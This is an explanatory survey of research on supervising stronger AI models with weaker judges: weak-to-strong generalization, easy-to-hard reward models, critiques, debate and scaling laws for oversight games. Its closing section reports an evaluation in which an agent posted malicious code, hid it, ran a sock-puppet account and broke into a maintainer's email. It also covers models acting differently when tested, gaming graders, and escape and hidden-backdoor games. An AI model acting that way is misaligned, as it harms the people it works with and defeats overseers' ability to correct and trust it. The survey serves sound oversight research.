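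Some simple changes helped a lot on other tasks. One added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It can work only if the student's predictions are usually better than the labels, much as rewarding a model for confidence helps only when its most common answer is right.

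Using models of intermediate size, with each one labeling data for the next, helped in chess. It brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling.

### Why copying the judge's errors is the central risk

The student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,000 wrong by always preferring the answer that cites more sources. A student that learned which answers are better would disagree with those 1,000 labels, so it would score worse in training than a student that learned to predict the supervisor and matched every label.

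A small number of labels may not teach the student how the supervisor's judgments differ from good answers, especially if the student already learned in pretraining what a good answer looks like. But each additional label strengthens the training incentive to predict the supervisor's judgments instead. As Burns and colleagues note, a student with unlimited data should copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels.

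In the experiments, when the supervisor was much weaker than the student on the reward modeling task, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every label once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on this task and about 15 points more on language tasks. But finding the peak required the correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human competence.

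Larger experiments had the same result. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and others in which adding examples labeled by a weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage over that model, even when the student was far more capable. Theorists have proposed several reasons why students can beat their supervisors, including that students can represent more, that developers limit how closely students fit the labels, and that training stops before students have learned all the supervisor's errors. If early stopping is the reason, the advantage would disappear with further training.

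A student model can copy many of its supervisor's errors and still be more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of the supervisor's correct labels and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 examples, the student matches 63 of the 70 correct labels and corrects 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so it gets 75 right. If it copied 80% of the wrong labels instead, it would correct only 6 and get 69 right, slightly fewer than its supervisor.

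Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may not hold when people are the supervisors. A small model's mistakes may be unfamiliar to a large model and hard for it to predict, but a large model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and could be very good at predicting human mistakes. The large models had also been trained on text written by people who could do these tasks well, and there may be no comparable text for tasks that nobody can do.

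*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a supervisor's value depends on the student as well as on the supervisor's accuracy, because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. For example, one supervisor might be right 80% of the time but favor the longer answer whenever it is wrong, while another is right 75% of the time and its errors follow no pattern. A student could learn more from the less accurate supervisor, because a preference for length is much easier to copy than errors with no pattern.

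In preference training, a reward model that copies the judge's errors is no worse than the judge, but the policy can learn to exploit those errors. It may then produce outputs on which the judge is wrong much more often than before.

### Training on easy problems

Developers can avoid some of these errors by collecting judgments only on tasks that people judge reliably. A model might learn to judge from accurate labels on easy problems, and then supervise training on hard ones.

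In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained reward models to judge solution steps on the easy problems, then used the models to score solutions to problems of every level. This could work because a solution to a hard problem often consists of steps that would be routine in an easy one. It's less likely to work when the hard problem needs an entirely new idea.

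The reward models were useful for choosing among solutions. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH500 when it wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem and the reward model weighted their votes. Models of this size trained only on easy problems got 43% to 46% with ordinary majority voting over 256 solutions. The advantage over majority voting was larger on harder problems.

Similar reward models helped with programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt and 10.7% when a reward model chose the best of 16 attempts. On competition problems, the same change raised the share solved from 0% to 3%, which was only three problems.

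Training the policy with these reward models did much less for hard problems. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500.

| Training | Easy problems (%) | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarding final answers | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 |
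| DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 |

The best models reached 34.0% overall, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on problems of every level. But almost all the improvement came on easy problems. On hard problems, the score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. Training with DPO on the reward model's scores for hard problems made the model worse at them.

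With a different dataset, which had human labels for individual steps, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%. PPO on easy problems alone reached 14.1%, so most of that gain didn't require judging hard problems.

Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a separate set of problems that included hard ones with known answers. Developers couldn't do that for tasks beyond human competence. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that a judge trained on easy problems can help select solutions to harder ones, but only weak evidence that it can train a model to solve them.

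### Newer methods and where they fail

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, researchers try to pass on what a weak supervisor has learned to a strong model without the supervisor's limitations. One approach is to transfer the change that training made in a weak model rather than the model's answers. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. In one, developers compare a weak model's token probabilities before and after training, then multiply a strong model's probabilities by the same factor.

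Suppose training raises a weak model's probability of choosing the better of two options from 20% to 40%. Its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of about 2.67. Applying the same factor to the odds of a strong model that chooses the better option 70% of the time would raise its probability to 86%. Training the strong model to imitate the weak model's answers would instead pull it toward 40%. Transferring the change helps only if training improved the weak model, because a harmful change would transfer just as well.

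*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) combines this idea with DPO. It uses the contrast between a weak model before and after preference training to guide the weak model to write better responses. The strong model first imitates those responses, then trains with DPO on preference pairs built from the same contrast.

Other methods try to identify which of the supervisor's labels to trust. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a small neural network uses the weak model's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, and the student learns only from labels that seem reliable. The student can then supervise a stronger model, and the gains build up over several rounds. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects reliable labels for judging individual steps of reasoning in biology. Developers can't read human evaluators' internal activity this way, so they would need another clue, such as how confident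 evaluators are or how long they took.

Weak supervision can also work on tasks with many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on a weak model's attempts at interactive tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. The strong models consistently did better than the weak one and recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert attempts. On one task, a model trained with only six attempts did better than the expert-trained model, which was supposed to be the ceiling.

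Preference training on weak data has sometimes made strong models worse. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) used an older preference dataset with fairly poor responses to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. DPO and a related method, SimPO, steadily lowered the model's performance. A method that trained on only the most informative tokens did better, apparently because the model learned fewer of the dataset's weaknesses.

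A reward model can also do well on familiar comparisons but fail on unfamiliar ones. *Trust Functions* notes that changes in the kind of data often amplify errors in weak labels, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models trained by weak supervisors on preferences from other domains. This matters for tasks beyond human competence because developers would use the reward model on the outputs for which they have no reliable labels.

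### Giving the judge help

In scalable oversight, developers try to improve the judge rather than rely on the model to generalize beyond it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the assistant. They evidently used some of the assistant's correct information without accepting all of its mistakes.

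A model can also help the evaluator by writing a critique that points out possible flaws in an output. The evaluator then only has to check whether the flaws are real, which is usually much easier than finding them.

Critics also raise false alarms. Suppose an evaluator working alone accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Critiques expose half of the wrong answers that the evaluator would have accepted, but they also lead the evaluator to reject a tenth of the correct ones. With critiques, the evaluator accepts 81% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones.

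| Share of answers that are correct (%) | Verdicts right without critiques (%) | Verdicts right with critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 83 |
| 90 | 88 | 81 |

The same critiques make the evaluator more accurate when half the answers are correct but less accurate when 90% are, because there are then more correct answers to wrongly reject. In both cases, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers grows from 60 to 66 percentage points, so correct answers stand out slightly more and the critiques may still help training. Reporting only the evaluator's overall accuracy could therefore give the wrong impression of whether critiques improve the training signal.

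In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Exposing the other's mistakes helps a debater win, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), trials in 2024 by Khan and others and by Kenton and others found that judges can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model. But those trials covered only a few models and didn't systematically compare judges of different ability.

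The theory of debate also offers some support. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Brown-Cohen and others that certain kinds of debate can be reliable with limited computation. A later paper from the group worked out conditions under which debate still works when debaters can use obfuscated arguments, which are so long and tangled that even a debater who knows the conclusion is false can't say which step is wrong.

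*Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes as a challenge for scalable oversight. A judge who starts out leaning toward the wrong answer may find the arguments for it more convincing, and hearing more arguments won't necessarily help. Engels and colleagues write that advanced debaters might cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they're true.

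### What happens as the ability gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to predict how well oversight will work as the overseen model pulls further ahead. They had language models play four games, with one side trying to escape oversight and the other trying to stop it. Each model got a rating for its skill on each side, using the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale:

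overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

If the opponent's rating is 400 points higher, the overseer's chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected skill at a game to stay flat for models too weak to play, rise steadily with general ability after that, and level off once models played perfectly. A simple counting game fit this pattern. The slope of the rising part matters most for oversight because it determines whether overseers or their opponents benefit more from becoming more capable.

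| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who benefits more from greater ability | Predicted success with a 400-point ability gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | Overseers | 13.5 |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Overseers | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Opponents | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Overseers | 9.4 |

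The 51.7% predicted for debate is the best result in the table, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so the judge contributes almost nothing. More encouragingly, on three of the four question sets tested, judges became more accurate as their general ability increased, while more capable debaters weren't noticeably better at winning. On the fourth, neither judges' accuracy nor debaters' success changed much with ability.

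In the test with hidden flaws in code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, greater ability didn't make the flaws harder to spot, so the result is less alarming than it looks.

The predictions already account for oversight in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The gap in ability is smaller at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. The next table applies the researchers' formula to invented cases in which the overseer and the model it oversees improve equally with general ability. The lead is how many rating points the overseer is ahead when both have the same general ability.

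| Overseer's lead at equal ability | Ability gap | Success in one stage (%) | Best number of stages | Success with that many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 200 | 500 | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| 800 | 500 | 85 | 3 | 93 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 24 | 6 | 86 |

Working in stages helps a great deal when the task strongly favors the overseer and very little otherwise. This gives developers a practical reason to design the judge's task carefully, for example by requiring the model to supply evidence that's easy to check. The pattern also fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose intermediate models helped in chess but not in reward modeling.

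The predictions depend on two strong assumptions, that the fitted lines hold for models more capable than any in the experiment and that success at one stage doesn't depend on what happened at earlier ones. But a flaw that one overseer misses could make the next overseer less trustworthy. The opponents were also ordinary models instructed to play a role, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave quite differently. Chatbot Arena ratings are only a rough measure of general ability, partly because they reflect what users like.

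None of the games involved preference training. The overseer wins a game by catching or stopping an opponent once, whereas preference training uses thousands of judgments to change the model, so it also matters whether the overseer's errors are random or easy to exploit. Engels and colleagues suggest applying their framework to RLHF next.

### Christiano's warning and the case for optimism

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, is now among the most prominent pessimists about AI. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years," meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published a week later (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he described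 the risk over the next year as closer to 10% than to 1%.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarizes the argument that training gives models an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second account posing as a user to argue for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

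This episode shows that a model can treat a human reviewer as an obstacle and try to manipulate them. An evaluator who reads only a persuasive final answer has less information than that maintainer had. The episode isn't direct evidence of what preference training teaches, though, because the agent was trying to complete a task rather than win a comparison.

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's view that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what an evaluator seems to be looking for. Better judges can't fully solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever it expects to be watched, even a perfect judge will see only good behavior, and the comparisons won't show what the model does at other times.

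Other researchers have given reasons to expect assisted judging to keep up with stronger models, at least for a while. Burns and colleagues argue that a supervisor doesn't have to teach a strong model anything new. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so supervision only has to bring that knowledge out. That would be much easier than checking the code line by line, although the poor results on reward modeling show that supervision doesn't bring the knowledge out automatically.

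The progress that makes models harder to judge can also help their judges. A person working with a capable AI assistant is closer in ability to the model being judged than a person working alone. In three of the four games Engels and colleagues studied, overseers gained more from greater ability than their opponents did. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems generalized better as judges than as problem solvers. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people benefited from an assistant even though it was unreliable.

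These results are encouraging for judges' accuracy, but they come from tasks where researchers knew the answers and could measure whether the help worked. They provide less evidence about tasks where the assistant and the model being judged might make the same mistakes, and very little about models that behave differently when they aren't being tested.

The two sides may disagree less about the near future than their conclusions suggest. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing flaws in rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution as they improve. People would then need to judge whether that solution works, and it could be one of the hardest outputs to check.
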